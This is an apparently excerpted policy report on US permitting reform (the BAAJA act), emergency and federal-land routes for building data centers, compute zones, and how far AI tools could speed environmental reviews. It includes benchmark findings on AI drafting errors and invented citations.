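The House of Representatives first passed a narrower bill, the SPEED Act, which would have changed NEPA and limited lawsuits. The vote in December 2025 was 221–196, with 11 Democrats in favor, according to AP's *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025). The main wind developers' association dropped its support after a late change let the Trump administration keep blocking some offshore wind farms.

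Meanwhile, two Republican and two Democratic senators were negotiating a broader bill in private. They published a 417-page text on September 30, 2026, and a 494-page replacement in November. The replacement added 13 sections and changed 37 others, according to Volts' *The federal permitting bill has been updated. What changed?* Some details that lawyers described in October may therefore be out of date.

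The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on November 19, with 15 Democrats in favor. The House approved the Senate's version 249–176 on December 1. House Democrats voted 165–46 against it, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026).

### What the act does to reviews and lawsuits

The act keeps the one-year and two-year limits and adds deadlines for the steps before and after the review. The September text gave an agency 60 days to decide whether an application was complete and another 60 to choose the level of review, according to National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026). After the review, an agency usually has 120 days to decide on the permit, according to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*.

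On those figures, a project that needed an EIS could wait 32 months from application to decision without any agency missing a deadline. About 28 of those months would come after the notice of intent, compared with a recent median of 30 for that stage. The deadlines would therefore shorten the typical review only slightly, but they could shorten the slowest reviews much more if agencies meet them.

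The September text tried to enforce the deadlines by restricting travel at agencies that missed them and by letting developers seek court orders, according to National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026). But an agency could meet its deadlines by cutting consultation. The text did not require agencies to take public comments on a draft EIS, though they would still take them at the start of the review.

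The limits on lawsuits change more. Opponents used to have six years to bring most NEPA suits and now have 150 days. Under the September text, they must also go straight to a federal appeals court, which removes one round of litigation. A court that finds a review inadequate must send it back to the agency but leave the approval in force. National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review* (2026) adds that a judge could not issue a preliminary injunction over a NEPA violation alone.

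The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that opposed the act, reads the version the Senate passed in much the same way. Its *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* describes a judge who stopped a data center on public land in Nevada until the government did the required review. NRDC argues that under the act, a judge couldn't do that even if the government skipped the review completely.

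These limits mainly shorten the period in which lenders worry that a court will void a permit. The appeals court could not have thrown out the Uinta Basin railway's approval in 2023 over NEPA alone if the limits had applied to it. Opponents may file as many suits as before, but they will have to file sooner and will have less chance of stopping construction.

The act also limits agencies' power to revoke or change existing permits. Some Democrats wanted this because Trump had blocked wind projects. Justin Pidot, an environmental lawyer at the University of Arizona, warns that an outgoing administration could issue a thousand permits without proper review and leave its successor unable to undo them, according to TPR's *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill that both sides say will reshape* (2026). *Contractor* reports that the act makes exceptions for fraud, violations of law and immediate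 threats to health or the environment. If courts read the exception for violations of law broadly, the successor could still revoke many of the permits that worry Pidot.

For a data center on private land, the most useful change may be to wetlands permits. A developer can now fill up to two acres of wetlands or streams under a general permit, four times the old limit, according to NRDC. A general permit avoids the separate federal decision that could trigger a NEPA review of the project. Many developers could redesign a campus to fill no more than two acres, though this would not be possible for a fab on a site as wet as Micron's.

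### Power lines and the cost of connecting data centers

The act makes it easier for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve an interstate power line when a state doesn't. In the September text, using this power inside a federally designated corridor no longer triggered a NEPA review, which removed one reason developers had avoided it. Some upgrades to lines and gas pipelines in existing corridors are also exempt from NEPA and historic-preservation review, according to Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026).

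A transmission line like SunZia could gain a lot from this and from the deadlines. Data centers will benefit later, because a line approved in 2028 would still take years to build.

The act also makes data centers pay more of the cost of connecting them to the grid. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes two sets of rules. FERC must revise its pricing policy so that data centers pay a fair share of the existing grid's cost and the cost of any expansion they need. A utility that serves a data center load of 20 megawatts or more also can't charge other customers for the added cost of new power plants, local wires or long-distance lines.

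Suppose a utility spends $300 million on equipment for one campus and expects to recover it evenly over 20 years, but the campus closes after five. Other customers could have to pay the remaining $225 million. The act requires the utility to get a financial guarantee before it builds, and the developer stays responsible for the unrecovered cost.

This should discourage some of the speculative requests that fill the connection queue, as Texas tried to do with its 2025 law. States may also award connections to the projects that offer other customers the most, instead of serving applicants in the order they applied. But Legal 500 calculates that the final FERC rule could take about two and a half years, until mid-2029.

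The cost rules may also weaken one of the main local objections to data centers, which is that they raise household electricity bills. The rules won't satisfy residents who object to noise or to a large building across the street.

### Objections to the act

Opponents complained first about how quickly Congress acted. The Senate held no hearings on the bill and skipped the usual committee stage. The bill's sponsors then amended it without accepting changes from other senators. Xan Fishman of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that supported the bill, replied to TPR that Congress had been debating permitting for more than a decade. Congress had debated the general subject for that long, but the public had the bill's full text for only two months.

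Tribal governments objected most to changes to the National Historic Preservation Act. Section 106 of the act requires federal agencies to consider how a project would affect historic and sacred places, and to consult tribes. Many of these places are on land that tribes no longer own, so consultation is often the tribes' main way to protect them. BAAJA removes the duty to consult on some projects, according to *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate* (Huntington, 2026).

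The sponsors say their November changes, such as dropping a new federal definition of sacred properties, took account of tribal views. The National Congress of American Indians called the changes superficial. It said agencies could still bypass a tribe's preservation officer and sign an agreement with a federal advisory council, according to McKie B.P. (2026), in *Tribal organizations, environmental groups oppose advancement of BAAJA*. But the Crow Tribe in Montana supported the bill, KUNC's *Indigenous leaders voice concerns about sovereignty amid Senate advancement of “BAAJA” bill* (2026) reports.

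Representatives Tom Cole, a Republican and Chickasaw citizen, and Sharice Davids, a Democrat and Ho-Chunk Nation member, wrote a 51-page amendment to restore consultation, but the House Rules Committee blocked it. Davids voted against the bill. Cole voted for it because he doubted that the Senate would act again if the House changed it, according to KGOU's *Congress passes reform bill opposed by tribes, supported by Oklahoma legislators* (2026).

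Before Trump signed the act, the Senate unanimously agreed to a separate change that would narrow the exemption from historic-preservation review to projects whose only federal connection is funding, according to UA.News' *US Senate approves BAAJA amendments, narrows review exemptions*. The change still needed House approval.

Environmental groups were divided over the bill. Supporters wanted more power lines, which wind and solar farms need to reach customers. NRDC also supported the transmission provisions, but its executive director, Christy Goldfuss, said they made up only about a quarter of the bill, according to WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026). Opponents expect the rest of the bill to speed up gas plants and pipelines while Trump continues to hold back wind power. TPR reports that his administration recently approved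 41 wind projects from a backlog of about 400.

Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the Democratic sponsors, predicts that the act will cut emissions by gigatons and promises close oversight of how Trump applies it. Several Democrats wanted to wait until January, when their party takes control of both chambers. Former energy secretary Jennifer Granholm answered that a stronger bill "would still need this president's signature", according to Scripps News (2026).

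The deadlines don't settle this argument, because an administration can still approve gas plants early and leave wind farms until the last permitted day, or reject them on time.

### Germany, the European Union and Britain

Germany combined several of these methods in 2022, after Russia cut its gas deliveries. A law passed that May allowed floating terminals for imported liquefied gas to skip environmental impact assessment if the country needed them to avert a shortage. It also shortened public comment periods and let some work start before final approval. Lawsuits went directly to the highest administrative court, and construction could continue while they were pending.

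Crews started building the first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven on the North Sea, in May 2022, and it opened that December. German projects of this kind normally take several years. The law accounts for only part of the time saved, because the government also paid for much of the work and leased a ship that could turn liquid back into gas, which avoided the need to build a plant on land. The same law applied at Stade, near Hamburg, but the terminal there was still unfinished in 2025 amid a dispute between its operator and the port developer.

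Germany also needed only a handful of terminals, which the law listed by location, so officials could put other work aside for them. Permit offices would not have enough staff to do the same for hundreds of data centers a year.

The European Union gives fabs priority without setting a firm deadline. Under the European Chips Act of 2023, governments must give qualifying fabs the highest priority status that national law offers. They may also treat a fab as serving an overriding public interest, which makes exceptions to some environmental rules easier to justify. Subsidies still need separate approval from the European Commission, as they did for TSMC's Dresden fab. In April 2025, the Commission announced that it would propose a law to speed up permits for data centers that use energy and water efficiently.

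Britain has gone further by letting some data center projects bypass the local council. Since January 2026, developers in England have been able to ask ministers to treat a data center as nationally significant. If ministers agree, the national government decides whether to approve it. Factories could already use this route.

The national route isn't always faster. English councils are supposed to decide large applications within 13 weeks, or 16 if the project needs an environmental assessment, though they often take longer. National applications took an average of 4.2 years in 2021, up from 2.6 in 2012. A law passed in December 2025 removed a compulsory round of consultation before developers apply, which ministers said could save up to a year, and reduced the number of times opponents can bring a hopeless case to court. A developer with a friendly council would probably still do better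 to apply locally, while the national route is more useful to one that expects the council to refuse.

### Why these federal laws don't reach zoning

BAAJA gives a US developer no such alternative when a rezoning fails. Legal 500 notes that whether a data center gets built still depends on community support and on state and local zoning and permits. The act would not have changed the vote in San Marcos, Texas, or kept Vantage in Aurora, Colorado. It also doesn't override state environmental laws, so the suits over Micron's fabs and the Imperial County data center could still go ahead.

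Congress could probably go further. In 1996 it stopped local governments from effectively banning mobile phone service and required them to decide on new towers within a reasonable time. A similar law could let councils regulate the noise and design of data centers but not exclude them altogether.

Political opposition to data centers makes such a law unlikely soon. Anger over data centers helped elect a wave of Democrats who promised to restrict the facilities, according to Scripps News, and some senators tried to use BAAJA to ban data centers from public land. For now, a developer facing a hostile council has to persuade the state to overrule it or find land that the council doesn't control.

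## Can emergency powers, federal land or special zones overcome local refusal?

Building on federal land is the most dependable way around a town's refusal of a data center, because local zoning mostly doesn't apply there. Emergency powers mainly help with other delays. They can shorten some federal reviews, keep an old power plant running or move an equipment order up the queue.

| Power | What it can do | What a new project still needs |
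|---|---|---|
| National energy emergency | Shorten federal review of some energy projects | Zoning, state permits, grid connection |
| Section 202(c) order | Keep an existing plant running, even in breach of environmental rules | Everything |
| Defense Production Act | Pay for energy projects and put chosen equipment orders first | All permits, unless courts let an order override state law |
| Federal land | Avoid most local zoning | Federal review, air permit, water, power |

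### The energy emergency

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025. Such a declaration lets officials use emergency powers that Congress has already written into other laws, so they can waive only what those laws allow.

That April, the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures for energy projects that need its approval. It aims to finish an environmental assessment in about 14 days and a full impact statement, which normally takes more than two years, in about 28 days. The next month, the department approved a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. The procedures cover fossil fuels, uranium, geothermal energy and hydropower, but not wind or solar.

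A data center isn't an energy project, so it benefits only if its power plant or pipeline needs Interior's approval.

Emergency declarations can also slow projects down. In August 2026, Trump declared another emergency over foreign-made grid equipment. The declaration lets the Energy Department ban or restrict purchases it considers a security risk, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order; DOE Seeks Industry Input*. If the department restricts many transformers, buyers will wait longer for those from the remaining suppliers.

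### Emergency orders to power plants

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order a plant to generate or deliver power during an emergency. The section protects operators from penalties if obeying an order breaks an environmental law. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts up to 90 days, but the department can renew it without limit. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 orders between 1977 and 2024, mostly for storms and heat waves, and 61 in the last two years.

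In May 2025, the Department of Energy issued an emergency order to keep J.H. Campbell, a 1,560-megawatt coal plant in Michigan, available a week before it was due to retire. Michigan sued, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 3–0 that the department had exceeded its authority (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*).

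The court called section 202(c) "a narrow, last-resort backstop". Congress left decisions about building and closing plants to the states, so the department must show that the grid needs immediate action and that the state won't act in time. The department had also argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, but the court said ordinary planning could deal with those risks. Projected growth in data center demand is usually this kind of risk, so it would rarely justify an order by itself.

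The ruling has not closed the Campbell plant. By my count of 90-day periods, the department was already on its sixth order for the plant when the court struck down the first.

In November the Energy Department issued a seventh order keeping a Michigan coal plant available, which runs until February 12, 2027, according to FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available*. The D.C. Circuit has ruled against the department's use of emergency authority, and the department has asked the full court to rehear the case. A coalition of states led by West Virginia supports the request, arguing that the ruling limits the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. If the ruling stands, it could expose more than 40 other orders and extensions to challenge, according to Benesch's *D.C.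 Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026).

Energy Secretary Chris Wright says that keeping coal plants available has prevented blackouts. Environmental groups say there is no evidence that the grid ever needed Michigan's Campbell coal plant, according to CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the plant's owner has spent more than $300 million keeping it open.

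Keeping a plant open adds to a region's electricity supply, but it doesn't give a data center a site or a grid connection. The government can also use its emergency powers against data centers. An order in October 2026 allowed an electricity distributor to make large customers switch to their backup power if needed, according to Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*.

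### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president two main tools. Title I lets the government make suppliers fill chosen orders before other customers' orders. Title III lets it offer loans, grants and purchase commitments to industries it considers essential to national defense.

In April 2026 Trump authorized support under Title III of the Defense Production Act for coal, gas, oil, the grid and large energy infrastructure. Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* explains that he waived several of the act's conditions, such as waiting periods after notifying Congress. He didn't waive environmental permits, and the authorizations came with no new money.

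Congress provided $1 billion for energy projects under the Defense Production Act in 2025 (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*), far less than the cost of a single large AI campus. By October 2026 the administration was using the act to fund a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026) and grid improvements (Boudreau, *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, 2026).

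Title I could save more time. Suppose the campus from the earlier example generates all its own power and needs no grid connection. Site approval and construction together take 30 months and the turbines take 36, so it opens in month 36. A priority order that cut the turbine wait to 18 months would let the campus open in month 30, with site approval on the critical path, but some other customer would get its turbines later.

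The administration has also claimed that orders under the act displace conflicting state law. It made this argument in March 2026, when it ordered the oil company Sable Offshore to restart a California pipeline that state regulators had kept shut. California challenged the order in court. A ruling for the administration might encourage it to try something similar for a power plant, though ordering a company to use an existing pipeline is a smaller step than approving a new plant.

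Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries.

### Why local zoning stops at federal land

The Constitution gives Congress power over federal property, and federal law overrides conflicting state and local law. A county therefore can't use its zoning code to stop the federal government from building on federal land.

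A private company that leases federal land has less protection from state rules than the federal government itself. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest. The Court assumed that the state couldn't decide how the land was used, but ruled that it could still regulate environmental damage. A tenant is usually best protected on military bases where the state has given up most of its authority.

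A lease of federal land is a federal decision, so it can also trigger a NEPA review, which many private campuses avoid. The lease may still be worthwhile for a developer facing a hostile council, because the agency doing the review usually wants the data center.

The tenant still needs the usual air permit, water supply and power agreement, and any new power line outside the federal site needs its own permits.

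### The Energy Department's sites

In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers. It aimed to finish construction by the end of 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Weighs Impact of AI Data Centers on Rural Communities*. Progress since then has been uneven.

| Site | Planned data center | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | Partners announced in March 2026; lease unfinished in August |
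| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | Developer chosen in July 2026; lease unfinished in August |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | Lease negotiations announced in July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Not settled | Department turned down proposals for now |

The investment company Brookfield plans a $100 billion campus at Paducah, a former uranium-enrichment plant. The campus is due to be completed in 2031, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026), or in 2032, according to the partners' statement in Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. Parts may open sooner. But private campuses can be finished in a little over four years, so Paducah doesn't look unusually fast.

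The Kentucky site already has roads, water infrastructure and transmission capacity, but it needs a 2-gigawatt gas plant, which would be the state's largest, and state regulators must approve the power agreement. At Portsmouth, the utility AEP was still planning the route of a new high-voltage line in March and preparing to consult landowners. Even a project on federal land can therefore depend on neighbors who oppose it.

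At Savannah River, the engineering contractor Amentum still has to agree on a lease and get permits and federal approvals, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that the Department of Energy's only stated reason for setting Oak Ridge aside was that it was concentrating on Ohio and Kentucky. The two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoria, but these don't apply within the city.

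The military is leasing land too. The investment firm Carlyle and the data center company CyrusOne are developing projects on Army property in Texas and Utah, according to TechRadar's *New US bill seeks to block data centers from federal forests*.

### Public land and the bills to close it

The Interior Department has far more land. A US Geological Survey study identified an area nearly the size of Montana that might suit data centers, according to ProPublica's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*. The department has pushed the Bureau of Land Management to list promising sites, according to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers*. Much of this land is far from the power lines, water and fiber that Paducah already has, so only a small part may be useful soon.

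In November 2026 Representative Maxine Dexter, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Protecting Our Public Lands from Data Centers Act. It would bar data centers and their supporting infrastructure from land managed by the Interior Department or the Forest Service unless Congress authorized them, and would restrict the sale or transfer of such land for data centers. The bill doesn't cover Energy Department or Army land, so it would not affect Paducah or the Army projects.

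In July, Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan introduced a bill that would cover federally managed land more broadly. House Republicans blocked it, but she plans to revive it. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon tried to add a ban to the permitting act, but Republicans blocked a vote on his amendment.

Supporters of a ban on new data centers should find it easier to get votes after Democrats take control of Congress in January. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* cites an ABC News poll in which 66 percent of Americans opposed building more data centers in the country. But Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the number normally needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump could veto a ban. They may have more success attaching limits to spending bills that he needs to sign.

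### Special compute zones

In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favors faster technological development, proposed that the government set aside "special compute zones" for AI campuses. Each zone would host clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, and together they might eventually supply tens or hundreds of gigawatts. IFP chose 5 gigawatts because Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a single supercomputer of that size for as early as 2028.

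The government would look for sites where developers could build quickly, such as federal land, retiring coal plants and areas with good geothermal resources. It would help finance power plants, exempt some of its financing from detailed NEPA review and use the Defense Production Act to get turbines and transformers sooner. A White House "czar" would coordinate the agencies.

In return, companies would have to protect their models from the most capable foreign spies. IFP argues that companies underinvest in security because each fears falling behind its rivals. If faster access to power depended on better security, protecting a model would no longer put a company at a disadvantage.

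The value of this offer depends on how much time it saves. By Nieboer's estimate, each year of delay before construction costs a 5-gigawatt campus nearly $5 billion, so a company might accept expensive security rules to save a year. It would have much less reason to do so if Texas or Abu Dhabi offered the same speed without them.

Parts of IFP's legal plan look weak. It cites a 1981 Supreme Court case, *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, to suggest that courts would be lenient about incomplete NEPA reviews. But that case concerned the secret storage of nuclear weapons, and companies announce their data centers publicly. IFP also relies on an emergency provision in the central NEPA regulations, which the White House has since withdrawn, though agencies can write their own versions.

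In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centers, with requirements on clean power and security. President Trump replaced that order in July. His order still offered federal land, but it dropped the clean-power requirement and didn't make permitting help conditional on the security duties the Institute for Progress (IFP) wanted.

The AI company Anthropic made a similar proposal that month in *Build AI in America*. It estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and that training a single leading model could take 5 gigawatts. It asked the government to lease Defense and Energy Department land to developers, review the environmental effects of many projects together, and speed up power lines and grid connections. Anthropic's proposal focuses more on removing obstacles to construction than IFP's, which makes federal help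 conditional on security. Anthropic would also benefit directly because it needs the computing capacity.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain announced AI Growth Zones in January 2025. The government looked for sites that could get at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030, and promised help with planning and grid connections. By January 2026 it had named zones at Culham in Oxfordshire and in North East England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. It also promised cheaper electricity from 2027 for data centers in some zones where the local grid has spare power.

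Zone status doesn't replace planning permission, and the government chose places with local backing, so the zones do more to reward willing councils than to overcome hostile ones.

The early results were mostly investment pledges. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a project planned partly for the North East zone, and cited energy costs and regulation. Quicker planning would not have solved the problem of energy costs.

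A case outside the zones shows the risk of overruling a council too quickly. In July 2025 ministers approved a data center at Iver, west of London, that the local council had refused. Campaigners sued, and in January 2026 the government conceded that the approval should not stand because of how it had handled the decision not to require an environmental impact assessment.

### What research on special economic zones finds

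Governments have created thousands of special economic zones, areas with lower taxes or different rules, usually to attract factories. China's are the best-known success. *The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013) compared Chinese municipalities that got zones at different times. The zones attracted foreign investment without driving out domestic investment, and wages rose faster than the local cost of living. But later zones brought smaller benefits and drew more companies away from other places.

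Special economic zones in other countries have had mixed results. Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019) used satellite images of night lights to measure growth in 346 zones across 22 emerging economies. Larger zones and those near big cities tended to do better, but few kept growing quickly for long. In a World Bank study of African zones, Farole (2011) found that infrastructure and efficient customs mattered more than tax breaks. Many of the African zones had unreliable power, one of the problems they were meant to solve.

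This research supports creating zones that supply something companies can't easily get elsewhere. A compute zone with 5 gigawatts of available power would do that, while one that offered only quick permits would leave companies waiting for turbines. The findings on later Chinese zones also suggest a government should create a few large zones rather than one in every region that asks. The comparison is limited because these studies measured investment, wages and growth, while a compute zone would be judged by how soon it opened.

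### Consent, costs and legal risk

The main objection to using federal land this way is that people who live beside a campus lose their vote on it. In Kentucky, a new group called Protect McCracken County has already raised questions about the Paducah project. Supporters reply that local boards weigh local costs and ignore national benefits. IFP argues that the country that builds the best training infrastructure will have outsized influence over AI, which no county board has reason to consider. The federal government is also elected, but by voters across the whole country, so a county of 70,000 people has very little say over what happens next to it.

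The objection is somewhat weaker at old industrial sites. Paducah enriched uranium for decades, and the Energy Department expects the campus there to bring about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). The objection is harder to answer on undeveloped public land used for grazing or hunting.

Neighbors may also end up worse off. The Paducah partners say they will pay for all the new generation, which should protect other customers from higher bills, but residents will still breathe the gas plant's exhaust. A county generally can't tax federal land, although some states let it tax a tenant's buildings or lease. The government could address much of this by requiring payments to the county and stricter pollution controls in the lease.

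Legal risk is harder to fix with money. Customers have paid to keep the Campbell coal plant open under emergency orders, but the appeals court has rejected the legal interpretation behind them. IFP estimates that a new gas plant takes about 20 years to pay for itself, so its lenders need permission that will survive both a lawsuit and a change of president. A signed lease on federal land, backed by a completed review, comes much closer to meeting that need than an emergency order that expires in 90 days.

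## Can AI speed up permitting?

Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, can already search old environmental reviews, draft parts of new ones and sort public comments. Developers of these tools report large time savings on some of those tasks. The savings on a whole review are smaller, because fieldwork, waiting periods and decisions take up much of the time.

### The tasks in a review

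| Task | What language models can do now | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering earlier studies | Find and summarize past reviews | Judge whether an old study still applies |
| Fieldwork | Help plan surveys and analyze the results | Visit the site, often in a particular season |
| Drafting | Write first drafts of many sections | Check the facts and citations |
| Consultation | Prepare letters and background papers | Negotiate with tribes and other agencies |
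| Sorting public comments | Split, summarize and group them | Decide how to answer them |
| Deciding | Set out the options and the evidence | Choose, and take legal responsibility |
| Defending the decision in court | Research cases and draft briefs | Sign the filings and argue the case |

Officials still make the permitting decisions themselves, for legal reasons as much as technical ones. A model could probably write a plausible record of decision today, but the agency is responsible for it and has to justify it to a judge.

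### Searching and drafting federal reviews

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center, has been building a set of tools called PermitAI since 2023. It began by collecting old NEPA documents, which agencies had kept in separate places and formats. The laboratory says the public version of the collection holds about 120,000 documents from 60,000 projects. The Clean Air Task Force used it for its study of energy reviews. Specialists can now search for what other agencies found at similar sites.

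Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* reports efficiency gains of around 50 percent in this kind of research. The laboratory bases that figure on its own beta test and does not explain how it calculated it.

An early test showed that finding the right passage matters. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 1,590 questions about nine environmental impact statements. GPT-4 scored 67 percent with no document, 64 percent with the full document and 74 percent when software first retrieved the most relevant passages. One possible reason the full document didn't help is that the researchers had to cut long ones to fit GPT-4's input limit. Half the questions had yes-or-no answers, which a model can often guess. All five models are now out of date, but PermitAI still relies on retrieving passages from its collection.

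*DraftNEPABench* tests AI on a harder task, drafting parts of environmental impact statements. Acharya, Lakha and colleagues worked with 19 experts to create 102 writing tasks from 22 published statements. They gave each task to three coding agents, which are programs that let a language model open files, search the web and revise its own work. The agents averaged 8 to 14 minutes per draft.

The experts scored drafts for 25 of the tasks from 1 to 5, where 3 means partially correct and 4 means mostly correct. Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 4.1, Google's Gemini CLI 3.4 and OpenAI's Codex CLI 3.2. These scores are somewhat generous, because the experts saw only the draft that AI judges had picked as each agent's best. The AI judges, who scored all the tasks, gave Claude Code 4.5 for clarity but only 3.5 for accuracy. The experts complained of imprecise facts, misplaced data and wrong citations.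 The agents ran on 2025 models, and the researchers expect newer models might score differently.

OpenAI (2026), which helped design the test, says the experts found that agents could save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time. The saving is small even though a draft takes only minutes to produce, presumably because an expert still has to check and correct it. The test also supplied the right source documents, which a real review may lack. Because the test covered only drafting, it doesn't support OpenAI's forecast that average approval times for federally reviewed projects will fall "from months to weeks".

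### Sorting public comments

PermitAI's largest reported time saving is in handling public comments. Its developers say that in more than ten real cases, one of its tools cut the time needed to sort and summarize comments by an average of 94 percent and grouped them much as experts did. The tool processed over 2,500 comments an hour.

At that rate, the tool could have sorted the 7,155 comments on Project Jupiter's gas turbines in about three hours. But New Mexico's regulators moved their target date by three months when they ordered a public hearing, and faster sorting wouldn't have made the hearing unnecessary. Staff also have to answer the comments, which the 94 percent doesn't cover.

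English planners are trying something similar for local plans, which set out where an area can build. Greater Cambridge's planning service developed a tool called PlanAI and began testing it with five more authorities, according to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). (MHCLG is England's housing and planning ministry.)

### Nuclear applications

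In a demonstration that the Department of Energy (2026) announced in March, the company Everstar used AI to turn a reactor's safety analysis into part of a license application. The tool produced 208 pages in a day, while a team would normally need four to six weeks. It also listed information that was missing.

The demonstration covered one chapter of an application. An expert who reviewed the result said it was what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", or first draft, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The applicant would save this time before filing, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would not necessarily decide faster, though it might if better applications left its staff with fewer questions.

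The NRC is also trying AI in its own work. Its *Licensing efficiencies* describes a pilot on an application for a uranium-enrichment plant, and staff use Microsoft's Copilot to look up precedents and compare documents.

Larger figures for nuclear licensing are projections. According to a study cited by the Department of Energy, AI could cut both document preparation and review by as much as 50 percent. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, claims a 65 percent cut in review time, but adds that adoption would need commitment from industry and government.

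### Planning records and building plans

The British government has published a more careful evaluation of Extract, a tool that turns scans of old planning documents, such as orders protecting trees, into digital maps. Extract produces a draft in about two minutes, while an officer needs between 15 minutes and two hours to do the work by hand.

*Extract evaluation* tested Extract on 413 documents and estimated that 59 to 72 percent of its drafts would need only minor edits. When the evaluators ran the same documents three times, Extract produced a good draft every time for 64 percent of them and never did for 22 percent. The evaluators concluded that Extract was "not suitable to be an automated solution" because an officer has to check every record.

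Extract cuts the time spent digitising planning documents by an estimated 40 to 55 percent, but confidence in that estimate is low because it is based on observing only a small number of users. A council with 600 documents would need about 260 hours instead of 515, a one-time saving of about seven weeks of one person's work. The ministry opened the tool to every English council in June, according to MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026). Good digital records may help planners decide later applications, but Extract doesn't assess those applications.

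A separate tool, Augmented Planning Decisions, is meant to help with that. The ministry is funding it through an £8.2 million contract with Google Cloud, and trials began in May 2026, according to MHCLG's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026). MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes a target of cutting the time for householder applications, such as home extensions, from eight weeks to four. A home extension is far simpler than a data center, but planners who spend less time on extensions would have more for large projects.

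Some American cities use software to check building plans against written codes. After the wildfires of January 2025, California arranged for Los Angeles to use Archistar's software to check plans for rebuilt homes. General-purpose AI agents may eventually do this work too, and *AEC-Bench* (2026) tests them on construction drawings. Automated plan checking can help with by-right approval but does little for a developer who still needs a rezoning.

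### How much faster would the whole review be?

Suppose, for illustration, that a review takes 24 months, with 10 months of drafting and analysis, 14 months of fieldwork, comment periods and decisions, and no overlap between them. If AI makes drafting and analysis *s* times faster, the review takes 14 + 10/*s* months.

| Effect of AI on drafting and analysis | Drafting and analysis | Whole review | Time saved overall |
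|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 24 months | 0% |
| 15 percent less time | 8.5 months | 22.5 months | 6% |
| Twice as fast | 5 months | 19 months | 21% |
| Ten times faster | 1 month | 15 months | 38% |
| Instant | 0 months | 14 months | 42% |

Making the drafting and analysis ten times faster saves nine months, but making them instant saves only one more month. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. If fieldwork and drafting overlap, as they often do, AI saves less.

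Saving nine months could still be worth up to about $375 million for a 500-megawatt campus, based on Nieboer's estimate of what delay costs before construction. The campus would save nothing if it then had to wait for its grid connection anyway.

AI could increase the number of reviews an agency completes more than it shortens each review. Suppose each review takes 12 months of specialists' labor, including 10 months of drafting and analysis. If AI made drafting and analysis ten times faster, each review would take 3 months of labor. The same staff could then handle four times as many reviews, even though each would still take 15 months from start to finish. This could keep backlogs from growing at agencies short of specialists.

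AI would speed up permitting less if developers filed more applications because AI made them cheaper to prepare, as already happens with requests for grid connections.

### Invented sources and lawsuits

Language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court cases that ChatGPT invented. An invented study in an impact statement would help opponents argue that the agency hadn't reasonably examined a project's effects.

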